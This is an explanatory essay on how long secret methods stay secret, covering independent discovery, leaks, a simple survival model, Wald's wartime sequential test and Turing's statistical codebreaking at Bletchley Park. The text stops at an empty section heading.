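# How Long Statistical and Algorithmic Methods Can Be Kept Secret

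## What it means to keep a method secret, and how such secrets end

Governments and companies sometimes discover a better way of doing something and keep it secret. A signals intelligence agency may have a statistical technique for breaking ciphers that no rival has thought of, or an AI company may know how to train a model for half of what its competitors pay. But an agency that classifies a technique also hides it from most of its own researchers, and a company that does not publish gives up credit and outside criticism. Whether secrecy is worth these losses depends largely on how long no one else knows the method. AI developers mostly seem to think it is. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train their models and fine-tune them.

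A *method* is a general procedure that anyone who understands it can apply to new problems. An *artifact* is a particular thing made with a method, such as a trained model, a dataset, a key or a machine. For example, a spy who steals a cipher key can read only the messages sent under that key, but one who learns a general way of breaking ciphers can use it on other ciphers too.

A method's secrecy can be measured over two periods, both starting when somebody discovers it. The *exclusive period* ends when the first outsider also has the method. The *official secrecy period* ends when the holder publishes the method or acknowledges having it. The two can differ by decades. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics had it within a few years, but the agency kept silent until 1997. Only the exclusive period measures an advantage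 over others. It is close to what researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, call a secret's "shelf life". The official period is easier to date because it ends with an announcement, but it can greatly overstate how long a secret lasted.

### How secret methods end

In *independent discovery*, an outsider finds the same method without any information from the holder. In a *leak*, information passes from the holder to an outsider by accident, by theft or when someone changes jobs. An outsider may also reverse-engineer the method from a product on sale, or the holder may publish it.

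When employees leave, a competitor can sometimes reproduce in months what took their old company years to develop. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation, and at first could grow one less than two inches across. By 1966, after 17 years and more than a million dollars, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had managed. Former Harshaw employees formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal eight months later. The trial court found that the former employees had used secret process information from their old jobs, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, which decided *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* in 1974. Some know-how of this sort is tacit, meaning that people have it but have not written it down, which makes it harder for a company to protect than a file.

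Harshaw had the law on its side, since trade secret law gives a remedy against theft and breach of confidence. It gives no remedy against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering, and the Court said that it "functions relatively as a sieve" where patent law acts as a barrier. A patent holder had to publish a full description of the invention and in return got 17 years of exclusive use, even against people who later made the same invention independently.

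How much outsiders can learn about a method depends on where its owner uses it. Rivals have almost nothing to examine if a codebreaking technique never leaves the agency, whereas millions of customers see samples of a chatbot's behaviour every day.

Even a product that reveals nothing about how it works can shorten the exclusive period, because it shows that the problem has a solution. The Court noted in *Kewanee* that competitors who learn this from an invention's public use may make an extra effort to find the solution themselves. Much of the risk in hard research is that there may be nothing to find. News of success removes that risk, so managers will fund searches they would have refused before, and researchers will persist with an approach after the first failures.

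### What research on multiple discovery shows

Keeping a method secret achieves little if several people were going to find it anyway. Sociologists have long collected evidence that such independent discovery is normal. In the best-known list, from 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas gathered 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes examples in which five men claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six the electric railway.

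The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples", and in 1961 he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Part of the evidence came from work that was very nearly secret. An essay in *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many findings unpublished, and that others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

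Lists of multiple discoveries support slightly less than people have concluded from them. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that such lists contain the people who succeeded and usually omit those who worked on the same problem and got nowhere. Without knowing how many people failed, nobody can calculate how many competent searchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. Merton added that if the number of searchers falls low enough, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

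A more basic objection is that a list of duplicate discoveries doesn't show how often duplication happens. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that start from all discoveries in a field and count the duplicates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Structural biology allows a better count, because almost every team deposits its protein models in a shared databank, usually before publication. There, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working independently on the same or a closely related structure. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of granted applications.

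Clancy then turned these figures into a forecast. If the original discoverer drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy offers as a plausible rate for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. Important ideas attract more searchers. In the protein data, the busiest cluster of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. An important idea is more likely to stay unpublished if its importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for it.

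Scientific communities cut off from each other provide rougher evidence, which counts against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. During the First World War, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. Soviet and American mathematicians diverged for much longer. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who over twenty years asked everyone in America who might know the answer to one problem, then learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on it.

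These rates are probably too low for secret methods, for two reasons. First, holders tend to hide the methods they think valuable, and rivals with similar aims will often be looking for the same ones. Second, publication stops others from searching, since there is no credit for coming second, while secrecy leaves them searching. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a case from one country's war effort in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*. Three military projects needed the solution to the same type of integral equation, but secrecy rules kept each from learning what the others had. Getting the result to all three took the equivalent of three independent discoveries and a delay of at least six months to a year. Wiener doubted that an enemy could easily have done as much damage by using the work.

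### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers found an early way around the problem of leaking methods. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not need to be secret, and that its capture by the enemy should cause no trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose and can change, should need to be secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system being used", as Hall and colleagues recount.

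The principle holds because a leaked key is easier to recover from than a leaked method. Users can pick a new key, and the thief's copy won't open anything they send afterwards. Someone whose method leaks can invent a different one, if there is one, but cannot make the outsider forget the original. Hall and colleagues add that hiding a well-built system does make an attacker's work harder, though it is a mistake to depend on secrecy.

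A sound cipher protects its users just as well when everybody knows how it works, so its designers can make the method public. Kerckhoffs's remedy does not extend to a trading rule or a cheaper way to train a model, because the value of these methods lies in rivals not having them. The owner of such a method has no key to change and must rely on the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs advised against.

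### A simple model of survival

A small formula helps to show which of these dangers matters most in a given case. Suppose that *m* outside groups are each likely to find the method at a yearly rate *a*, and that *k* insiders are each likely to leak it at a yearly rate *h*. If all these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates simply add. The chance that the secret is intact after *t* years is then

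$$S(t) = e^{-(m \cdot a + k \cdot h)\,t}$$

and the median lifetime is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the total rate. Reverse engineering can go into *a*. Deliberate release stays out, since the holder controls it.

In a hypothetical crowded field, five outside groups at a rate of 0.10 a year each and fifty insiders at 0.002 each give a total rate of 0.6 a year and a median lifetime of about 1.2 years. With only one outside group, at a rate of 0.02, and the same fifty insiders, the total falls to 0.12 and the median rises to about 5.8 years. Halving the number of insiders would raise the median to only about 1.3 years in the crowded field, but to about 9.9 years in the field with one outside group.

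| Case | Yearly rate of rediscovery | Yearly rate of leaks | Median lifetime | Chance intact after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded field, 50 insiders | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.2 years | 5% |
| Crowded field, 25 insiders | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.3 years | 6% |
| One outside group, 50 insiders | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.8 years | 55% |
| One outside group, 25 insiders | 0.02 | 0.05 | 9.9 years | 70% |

In the crowded field, rediscovery ends five secrets out of six, and halving the number of insiders extends secrecy by little more than a month. With one outside group and fifty insiders, leaks end five out of six, and halving the number of insiders extends secrecy by four years. Strict internal security therefore helps most with methods that nobody else is close to finding. Clancy's rediscovery rate of 10% a year for important ideas, which covers all rivals together, falls between these cases. At that rate,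 with fifty insiders, the median secret lasts about three and a half years.

The weakest assumption here is that the risks are independent. Outside groups read the same papers and buy the same equipment, so a new result or a faster computer can allow all of them to discover the method in the same year. Leaks by insiders are not independent either. Harshaw lost several employees to one competitor, and a single stolen document can reveal as much as many indiscretions. A partial leak may also help an outside group discover the method by showing it where to look.

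The record of multiple discoveries contains some evidence of this clumping. If discoveries were independent events with a common rate, the number of people making each one would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups of co-discoverers are extremely rare. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) instead found a long tail in Merton's 264 cases, a larger historical collection of 1,434, and the protein databank. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent. A long tail could also arise because far more people work on some problems than on others, and counts alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

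Either way, an average rate will mislead. Suppose every secret has fifty insiders, but half of the secrets are in the crowded field and half face the single outside group. The average total rate is 0.36 a year, and putting that in the formula gives under 3% of secrets surviving ten years. The true figure is 15%, almost all of them from the uncrowded half. A few secrets can therefore last very long even if most are short-lived.

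### Estimating leak rates, and the secrets nobody can count

The insider leak rate *h* is the only one of the formula's four numbers that somebody has tried to measure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) studied how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden, using nearly the same mathematics but leaving out the outside groups. For each of three exposed scandals, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved for the leak rate per person.

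The estimated rate was about 4 in a million per year for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, based on 30,000 people over six years. It was about the same for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, based on 6,700 people over 25 years. For faulty forensic work at the FBI, it was about 245 in a million per year, based on 500 people over six years.

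All of these are far below the 0.002 (2,000 in a million) in the example above. With fifty insiders, the median time before a leak would be over 3,000 years at Grimes's lowest rate and 57 years at the highest. But Grimes deliberately used inflated headcounts to get a rate that favoured the conspirators. The figure of 30,000 is the agency's entire staff, most of whom would have known nothing of PRISM. If only about 60 people had known enough to expose it, the same calculation would give 0.002. For the FBI, counting just the 28 hair analysts instead of the 500 forensic staff gives more than 0.004. The estimate changes by a factor of hundreds depending on who counts as an insider. Insiders are especially hard to count in organisations that practise *compartmentalization*, dividing information so that each person sees only the part needed for the job.

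The original equation was also correct only when the number of insiders stayed constant, as a critique in Little Atoms explained, though the error had little effect on the results. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced it with an equation that adds up the changing risk over time, and left the conclusions unchanged. The same repair works for the survival formula when *m*, *a*, *k* or *h* changes from year to year. The repaired formulas still assume that leaks are independent and that the process has no memory, so an insider who has kept quiet for twenty years is as likely to talk next year as a new recruit. Grimes kept this assumption in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

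These cases were also scandals, and people exposed them publicly because they thought the conduct wrong. An engineer who knows a clever training technique has no such motive, but may have a job offer from a competitor and would need to tell only one person there. There is no good reason to expect training techniques to leak at the same rate as scandals.

The most serious problem is that all three cases were secrets that had been exposed, as they had to be, because nobody can list the secrets that have held. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), following David Coady, argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this leaves no way to calculate what fraction of conspiracies come to light. Grimes concedes that relying on exposed cases may raise the estimated leak rate, but thinks the inflated headcounts more than offset this. That may be right for PRISM, but it is a guess about the relative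 size of two errors that nobody has measured.

Histories can include a method that leaked in 1992 but not one that an agency found in 1990 and still keeps secret, so averages over known cases probably understate how long secrets last. The public record can also overstate how long a holder was the only one with a method. An outsider who finds the method often has the same reasons as the holder to keep quiet, and then the exclusive period ends without either of them knowing. The record gives only the date when an outsider first disclosed the method, and other outsiders may have found it earlier.

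## Wald's sequential analysis, restricted from 1943 to 1945

In 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician working for the US government, devised a way of testing batches of goods that needs roughly half as many samples as the standard method. The government restricted the work that year and let Wald publish it in June 1945. Others had come close to the same idea, and some had already published.

### The question of stopping early

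Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group, which worked at Columbia University from 1942 to 1945. The group answered to the Applied Mathematics Panel, which supplied mathematical advice within the government's wartime research organisation. W. Allen Wallis, the group's director, published a history of it in 1980, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. The group's members included the economist Milton Friedman, and about thirty young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing. The group produced hundreds of analyses, on questions such as how to mix the ammunition in an aircraft's machine guns.

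A Navy captain complained to Wallis that trials of new ordnance were wasteful because they could use up thousands of rounds. He said someone "wise and experienced" could often see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the new design was much worse or much better than hoped. He wanted a mechanical rule for when to stop. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical paper on wartime mathematics, reports that factory inspectors also felt justified in cutting a test short when a lot looked very good or very bad, and that the Navy wanted to know whether they were right.

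Inspectors using conventional tests mostly could not stop early. These tests fix the number of items in advance, and their error rates hold only if the inspector waits for all of them. Stopping is safe once there are enough failures to reject the lot, because later items can't change the verdict. But an inspector who checks the results after every item, and stops as soon as the lot seems bad, is more likely to reject a good lot by chance.

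Wallis and Friedman thought that a test designed for early stopping might do better than the conventional test. It could be slightly less efficient if it ran to full length, but more than make up for this by usually finishing sooner. Friedman told Wallis that neither of them was likely to have a bigger idea in his lifetime. Wallis doubted that they could work out the mathematics, so they decided to give the idea to Wald, knowing that they might get little credit for it.

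Wald was unenthusiastic at his first meeting with Wallis and Friedman. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell the two men how to make them.

Wald was an exceptional mathematician, and the full theory took much longer than two days. Still, the speed suggests that the hard part was thinking of the question. An enemy statistician could have benefited from a leak without seeing Wald's report. It might have been enough to hear that a test that stops early can beat the best fixed-length test, since Wald himself first guessed that it couldn't.

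### How the test works

Suppose a buyer wants to accept lots in which 5% of the items are defective and reject lots in which 15% are. The buyer sets two error rates, α (the chance of rejecting a good lot) and β (the chance of accepting a bad one), at 5% each.

The inspector examines one item at a time and keeps a running total. Each item adds the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that result would be in a bad lot, divided by how probable it would be in a good lot. A defective item adds ln(0.15/0.05), or +1.10. A sound item adds ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11. The inspector stops when the total reaches either of two bounds:

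$$\text{reject at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = +2.94, \qquad \text{accept at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = -2.94$$

The inspector takes another item as long as the result stays between the bounds. The inspector rejects the lot if the first three items are defective, but must test at least 27 items to accept it. Wald called this procedure the *sequential probability ratio test*.

Let *A* be the upper bound, the probability ratio at which the inspector rejects the lot. Every series of results that ends in rejection is at least *A* times as probable in a bad lot as in a good one. The total probability of these series is the chance of rejection, so the chance of rejecting a bad lot, 1−β, must be at least *A* times the chance of rejecting a good lot, α. *A* can therefore be at most (1−β)/α, and Wald used that value. The lower bound follows in the same way. The true error rates differ slightly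 from the chosen ones because the last item inspected usually takes the ratio a little past the bound.

The sequential test needs an average of about 52 items for a good lot and 38 for a bad one, while a conventional test with the same error rates needs about 90. In a good lot, the total falls by an average of 0.051 per item. Since 95% of good lots end at the lower bound and 5% at the upper one, the average final total is about −2.65, and dividing that by −0.051 gives about 52 items. In a bad lot, the total rises by an average of about 0.070 per item, and the same calculation gives 38.

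Lots with defect rates in between take the longest to test. At a defect rate of about 9%, the total drifts neither up nor down, and the test takes about 71 items on average, still fewer than 90. A single test can run much longer. The statistician P. Armitage explains in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* that Wald suggested stopping the test after some large number of items and taking whichever decision then looked better.

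An inspector doesn't need to know any of this mathematics. On a graph of defective items against items examined, the two bounds become parallel straight lines, and the inspector plots points until one of them crosses a line. The same rule fits in a small table, which for this example would begin like this:

| Items examined so far | Accept if defectives number | Reject if defectives number |
|---|---|---|
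| 20 | too early to accept | 5 or more |
| 40 | 1 or fewer | 7 or more |
| 60 | 3 or fewer | 8 or more |
| 80 | 4 or fewer | 10 or more |

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved Wald's earlier conjecture that no test at least as reliable needs fewer items on average, whether the lot is good or bad. This makes the test harder to keep secret, because anyone looking for the test that needs the fewest items would be heading for the same answer. If the problem had many equally good solutions, a rival might find a different one.

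### Restriction and release

Wald set out the theory in a report dated September 1943. The National Defense Research Committee, which oversaw the Panel, had it classified as "restricted", the lowest grade of US military secrecy at the time. Wald (1945) explained in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that the committee wanted to keep the test from the enemy for a time because it saved so many observations and was so simple to use. In July 1944 the group issued a manual on applying the test.

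The test was valuable because so many people could use it, and that soon became a reason to end the restriction. Mina Rees, who helped run the Panel, later recalled that the Quartermaster Corps, which bought the army's general supplies, asked for an unclassified version early in 1945. Its inspectors already used sequential plans, and it wanted its contractors to use them too, so that they would notice a failing production process before it turned out many bad goods.

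Wald's paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in June 1945, two months before Japan surrendered. A US government catalogue marks both a reprint of the paper and the Statistical Research Group's ten-page memorandum, *Sequential tests of statistical significance* (1944), as "No longer restricted". Columbia University Press published the manual, *Sequential analysis of statistical data* (1945), as a loose-leaf volume. Official secrecy lasted a little over two years counting from Wald's phone call in early 1943, or 21 months counting from the restricted report.

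Some of the Panel's statistical work stayed secret for longer. In a 1946 volume, the National Defense Research Committee reported that it had declassified the work on inspection and was preparing two books from it. The volume itself, which dealt mainly with the accuracy of bombing, was marked confidential and carried a warning about the Espionage Act. Its cover sheet cites a 1960 memo and a 1966 letter as the authority for its release. Any factory could benefit from better inspection, but few people outside the armed forces had a use for bombing tables.

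By the end of the war, thousands of production facilities had used the sequential test, apparently with great success, according to the mathematician Bill Casselman in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. Rees cites a Quartermaster Corps count of at least 6,000 installations of sequential plans, with nearly 4,000 running at once.

A method used at so many plants seems unlikely to have stayed secret for long. If one person in each of 3,000 plants understood it, and each leaked at the rate of 0.002 a year used in the earlier example, the survival formula gives a median lifetime of about six weeks. At the lowest leak rate that Grimes estimated for exposed scandals, the median would be nearly 60 years, so the formula is of little use without a better estimate of the rate. But an inspector might have explained a sampling chart to a colleague at another firm without thinking of it as giving away a secret.

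Most inspectors could have leaked only a chart or table for one pair of defect rates, which did not explain how to draw a chart for a different product. The manual did, in elementary terms. But even a single chart could have given a trained statistician a strong hint, because it showed that the rule consisted of two parallel lines.

Knowing the test also didn't guarantee that an enemy would use it. In a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Medlin, Dennis and colleagues found that the US Defense Department had underused sequential analysis in recent testing, although the method began in its own wartime ballistics trials. The restriction may have denied Germany and Japan less of an advantage than the committee feared, while it harmed American contractors immediately.

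### Who else had the idea

Parts of the method were public long before 1943. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig described double sampling in the *Bell System Technical Journal*. An inspector takes one sample from a lot, and takes a second only if the first gives an unclear result. Walter Bartky extended this to many stages in a 1943 paper in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Armitage describes Bartky's procedure as very closely related to a special case of the theory that Wald was developing at the same time. Anyone with access to a good library could therefore read about a similar test in the year of Wald's restricted report.

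In Britain, the statistician George Barnard, who led a research group at the Ministry of Supply, worked on sequential inspection during the war. He pointed out that inspecting a batch this way is much like a game of chance in which two players bet until one runs out of money. Mathematicians had solved such problems in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and some of their solutions apply directly to sequential inspection. Wald also published a paper in the *Annals* in 1944 on cumulative sums of random variables. The test's running total is such a sum, so some of the relevant mathematics was in print while the test was still restricted.

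Wald started with the error rates that a buyer would tolerate and derived a scheme that met them, while Barnard started with a given scheme and worked out how it would perform. Someone with either result would have much of what they needed to derive the other, but Wald's is more convenient for designing a test.

Barnard's "parallel" work may not have been independent of Wald's. As allies, Britain and the United States shared research, and Wald's 1945 paper cites a report from Barnard's ministry about "a Wald sequential probability ratio test". British statisticians therefore had Wald's version before he published it. In a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, one statistician writes that who knew what between 1941 and 1945 is not easy to establish. The statistician also credits Alan Turing with a sequential method of scoring evidence, used in codebreaking, that came before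 Wald's and stayed secret for decades.

The length of the exclusive period therefore depends on how broadly one defines the method. The Statistical Research Group was never the only one to inspect in stages and stop when the evidence was clear. But until June 1945, it and the allies it told may have been the only ones with Wald's general test, whose bounds follow directly from the chosen error rates. Nobody seems to have documented that Germany or Japan had the general test before then, though they would have had no reason to announce it.

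### The aircraft memoranda

In about 1943 Wald wrote his best-known work for the group, a series of memoranda on how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage to those that came back. This is difficult because the planes with the most informative damage were lost. The memoranda came out only in 1980, so by a simple count of years they were secret for 37 years, far longer than the sequential test.

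Casselman works through an example from the memoranda. Of 400 planes sent out, 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Wald assumed that enemy fire accounted for all the losses. As a first approximation, suppose also that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. For each plane that really returned with two hits, there would then be 1/*q*² planes with two hits, and so on for the other numbers. Together these must make up the 20% of the fleet that was hit at all:

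$$\frac{0.080}{q} + \frac{0.050}{q^2} + \frac{0.010}{q^3} + \frac{0.005}{q^4} + \frac{0.005}{q^5} = 0.20$$

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Wald then dropped the assumption that all hits are equally dangerous and found limits on the survival chances instead of single values. One memorandum applied similar reasoning to different parts of the plane.

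The calculation works because Wald knew how many planes had set out, a number that nobody has for secret methods.

There is very little evidence that Wald confronted officers about where to armour planes, or that any armour changed as a result. In the popular story, officers show him a diagram of bullet holes and propose to armour the places with the most holes, and he persuades them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there did not return. Wallis supported part of this in 1980, when he wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald saw why this was a mistake. But Wald's memoranda are severely technical and contain no advice on what the military should do. The familiar pictures of planes covered in dots are not known to be his.

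The claim that the government kept this work secret until 1980 is even weaker. The economist Eduardo Fe states in a footnote to *Gone with the Planes* (2022) that the work was "initially classified", but he gives no source. That is plausible for wartime work on how to shoot down aircraft, but it would not show that the work stayed secret for the next 37 years. The Center for Naval Analyses, which published the memoranda in 1980, notes in its description of that edition that some copies were already available and that analysts had used the method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

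While moving house around 1980, Wallis found a large box of loose papers that he had collected when the group closed its office. He took it to Phil DePoy at the Center, who read everything, saved only the package of Wald's papers, and published them with light editing. Wald had died in a plane crash in India in 1950. For at least part of those 37 years, the papers remained unavailable to the public only because nobody had looked in the box.

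## Statistical codebreaking at Bletchley Park, secret for decades

A few years before Wald devised the sequential test, the mathematician Alan Turing found a similar way to add up evidence. He used it against the German navy's ciphers at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of the organisation that became GCHQ. The British government kept the work there secret until 1974, and GCHQ released two of Turing's papers on the mathematics only in 2012. By then the main ideas in them had been in print for decades.

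I. J. Good, a mathematician, joined Turing's team in May 1941 and became its main statistician. For thirty years after the war, he published wartime ideas without saying how they had been used. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces these publications to their origins using declassified documents.

### Measuring evidence in decibans

Turing explained the approach in a wartime introduction for newcomers, which an editor has since typeset as Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015). One example asks whether a certain man died of heart failure. Suppose that one man in five does, so the odds start at 1 to 4. This man died in bed, as do two-thirds of men with heart failure but only a quarter of other men. His dying in bed is therefore 8/3 times as probable if the cause was heart failure, and the odds rise by that factor:

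$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the theory is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the theory is false})}$$

Statisticians call the fraction a *Bayes factor*. Each independent piece of evidence has its own factor, and the factors multiply. A cipher problem could involve thousands of them, so Turing took logarithms, which clerks could add. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten is worth one *ban*. A *deciban* is a tenth of a ban and raises the odds by about 26%.

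In the example, dying in bed is worth 4.3 decibans. Turing added 3.8 because the man's father had died of heart failure and 10 because his bedroom was on the ground floor, for a total of 18.1. The starting odds of 1 to 4 count as −6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Good later called such a logarithm the *weight of evidence*.

Wald's test keeps the same kind of running total. Turing also included the starting odds, so he could calculate the probability that the theory was true.

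### Banburismus

The Enigma machine enciphered each letter through a plugboard and three rotating wheels. The German navy chose its three wheels from a set of eight and could put them in any order, which gave 336 possibilities. Bletchley Park tested these with an electromechanical machine, the Bombe, which took about 20 minutes for each. A single Bombe would have taken 112 hours to try them all. Turing's procedure, Banburismus, could identify the right-hand wheel in favourable cases, which left 42 possibilities, or 14 hours of work.

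Enigma's right-hand wheel moved one step with every letter. At a certain point in its rotation it also pushed the middle wheel forward, and on most of the wheels this "turnover" came at a different letter. Anyone who could locate the turnover could therefore work out which wheel was in use, although Zabell supposes that the designers thought the variety made Enigma safer.

Suppose two messages start with the wheels at AAA and AAH. After seven letters, the first machine's right-hand wheel reaches H. If the middle wheel has not moved, the machine is now at AAH, and from its eighth letter onwards it enciphers exactly as the second machine does from its first. Codebreakers who found that the messages lined up this way knew there was no turnover between A and H. That ruled out wheel 2, which had its turnover just after E.

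The codebreakers did not know in advance that the two starting positions were seven letters apart, because the navy enciphered the positions too. They had to test 50 alignments, sliding one message up to 25 places to either side of the other. *Bayes at Bletchley Park* (Simpson, 2010) describes the method. Staff punched each message as holes in a long paper sheet, laid one sheet over another in front of a light, and counted the places where the holes coincided, each of which marked a pair of matching letters. The procedure and the ban got their names from Banbury, where the sheets were printed.

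Messages in the correct alignment match more often because some letters are much more common than others in German. Enigma changed the letters, but two identical letters enciphered at the same setting still came out identical. In German naval messages, two letters matched about 1 time in 17, compared with 1 time in 26 for random letters. This gives the score in decibans for each pair:

$$\text{match: } 10\log_{10}\frac{1/17}{1/26} = +1.85 \qquad \text{mismatch: } 10\log_{10}\frac{16/17}{25/26} = -0.09$$

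If 100 pairs include 8 matches, the total is about 6.2 decibans, which multiplies the odds in favour of the alignment by about 4. Only one of the 50 alignments could be right, so the odds started at 1 to 49 and are now about 1 to 12. Even Simpson's example of 7 matches in 32 pairs would raise them only to 1 to 4.3.

Counting single-letter matches alone provided too little evidence. Each pair of letters in a correct alignment adds about 0.02 decibans on average, so raising the odds from 1 to 49 to even would take about 800 pairs, and Enigma messages were only about 200 letters long. Turing therefore gave extra weight to consecutive matches, which are likely when a common word appears at the same place in both messages. Turing's *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (2015) gives an example of a 105-letter overlap with one four-letter match, two two-letter matches and fifteen single-letter matches.

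Good soon made the scoring faster. He recalled in an interview (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*) that the staff had been writing scores to a tenth of a deciban. He suggested rounding to the nearest half-deciban and using that as the unit, which made most scores a single digit. He worked out that this lost little information, and thought it must have saved half the time.

Banburismus was in regular use from the summer of 1941 until September 1943, when there were enough Bombes to make it unnecessary. Good then moved to the section attacking Tunny, a machine that enciphered the German army's teleprinter messages, and brought the deciban with him. Staff there had been testing 1,271 possible settings for two of the wheels. If the best setting's score would occur by chance only once in 30,000 trials, they divided 30,000 by 1,271 and put the odds that it was correct at about 23 to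 1. The true odds were nearer 3 to 1. The staff had used the probability that a wrong setting would score at least that well, but they needed to compare the probabilities of getting that exact score from the right setting and from a wrong one. Zabell checked the lower figure with 1,000 simulated cases and got an average of 2.97 to 1.

### Estimating the chance of something not yet seen

Turing's best-known statistical invention came from a different part of the naval problem. For each message, the operator picked a three-letter group from a book of all 17,576 and enciphered it with one of nine tables. To find which table was in use, the codebreakers deciphered the groups with each table and looked for the one that produced the groups operators picked most often. They needed to know how often operators picked each group, but they had seen most groups rarely or never.

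Suppose they have seen 20 groups in all: ten different ones once each, three twice and one four times. The obvious estimate gives each group seen once a probability of 1/20, or 5%, and leaves nothing for groups that have not appeared yet. Turing's estimate uses the number of different groups, *n<sub>r</sub>*, that have appeared exactly *r* times in a sample of *N*:

$$p_r = \frac{r+1}{N} \times \frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

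A group seen once now gets 2/20 × 3/10, or 3%. All the unseen groups together get *n*₁/*N*, or 10/20, so the next group has an even chance of being new.

This is reasonable because we can treat each of the 20 observations in turn as new and count how often its group appears among the other 19. For ten observations, the group doesn't appear, so about half of new observations should be of unseen groups. For six, it appears exactly once, so groups seen once should account for about 6/20 of new observations. There are ten such groups, so each should account for about 3%.

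The formula fails for the groups seen twice in this sample because no group appeared three times, so the estimate is zero. In 1953 Good published the method with ways to smooth such gaps, and statisticians now call it *Good–Turing estimation*. It applies equally well to animal species and words in a language.

### What became public, and when

The government gave up the fact of its success first, then the machines, and the techniques last. Meanwhile, Good was publishing the mathematics separately.

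| Year | What became public | What remained secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Good's book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* explains weight of evidence and credits Turing | Any connection with codebreaking |
| 1953 | Good's paper in *Biometrika* gives the Good–Turing formula | Its use against naval Enigma |
| 1973 | Good publishes an extension of Turing's method for scoring repeated letters; the French general Gustave Bertrand reveals that Poland had broken Enigma in the 1930s | Britain's wartime successes |
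| 1974 | F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* tells the British story | Most technical details |
| 1975–76 | The government partly declassifies Colossus, the electronic machine used against Tunny | The codebreaking techniques |
| 1979 | Good lists Turing's statistical ideas and mentions Banburismus | What Banburismus was |
| 1993 | Good describes the work on Enigma in a chapter of the book *Codebreakers* | Turing's own papers |
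| 2000 | Good reveals the wartime use of Good–Turing estimation | Turing's own papers |
| 2012 | GCHQ releases two of Turing's papers | Probably some of Turing's postwar reports |

Bertrand's book attracted little attention, though Zabell thinks it helped persuade Britain to relent the next year. Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham had himself sworn wartime recruits to lifelong secrecy about "Ultra", the Allied name for intelligence from breaking high-level ciphers. Winterbotham's book revealed very little of the method. A review released by the CIA criticized him for hopelessly confusing the extent of the success and overlooking the other cipher systems.

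The computer scientist Brian Randell used the sensation as an excuse to ask again about Colossus. Randell (2017) recalls in *Ultra revelations* that permission to investigate the project and publish the results came in July 1975. When Good first spoke publicly about Bletchley Park, in April 1976, he discussed only the machines because nobody had told him he could discuss the techniques.

### How secret the mathematics was

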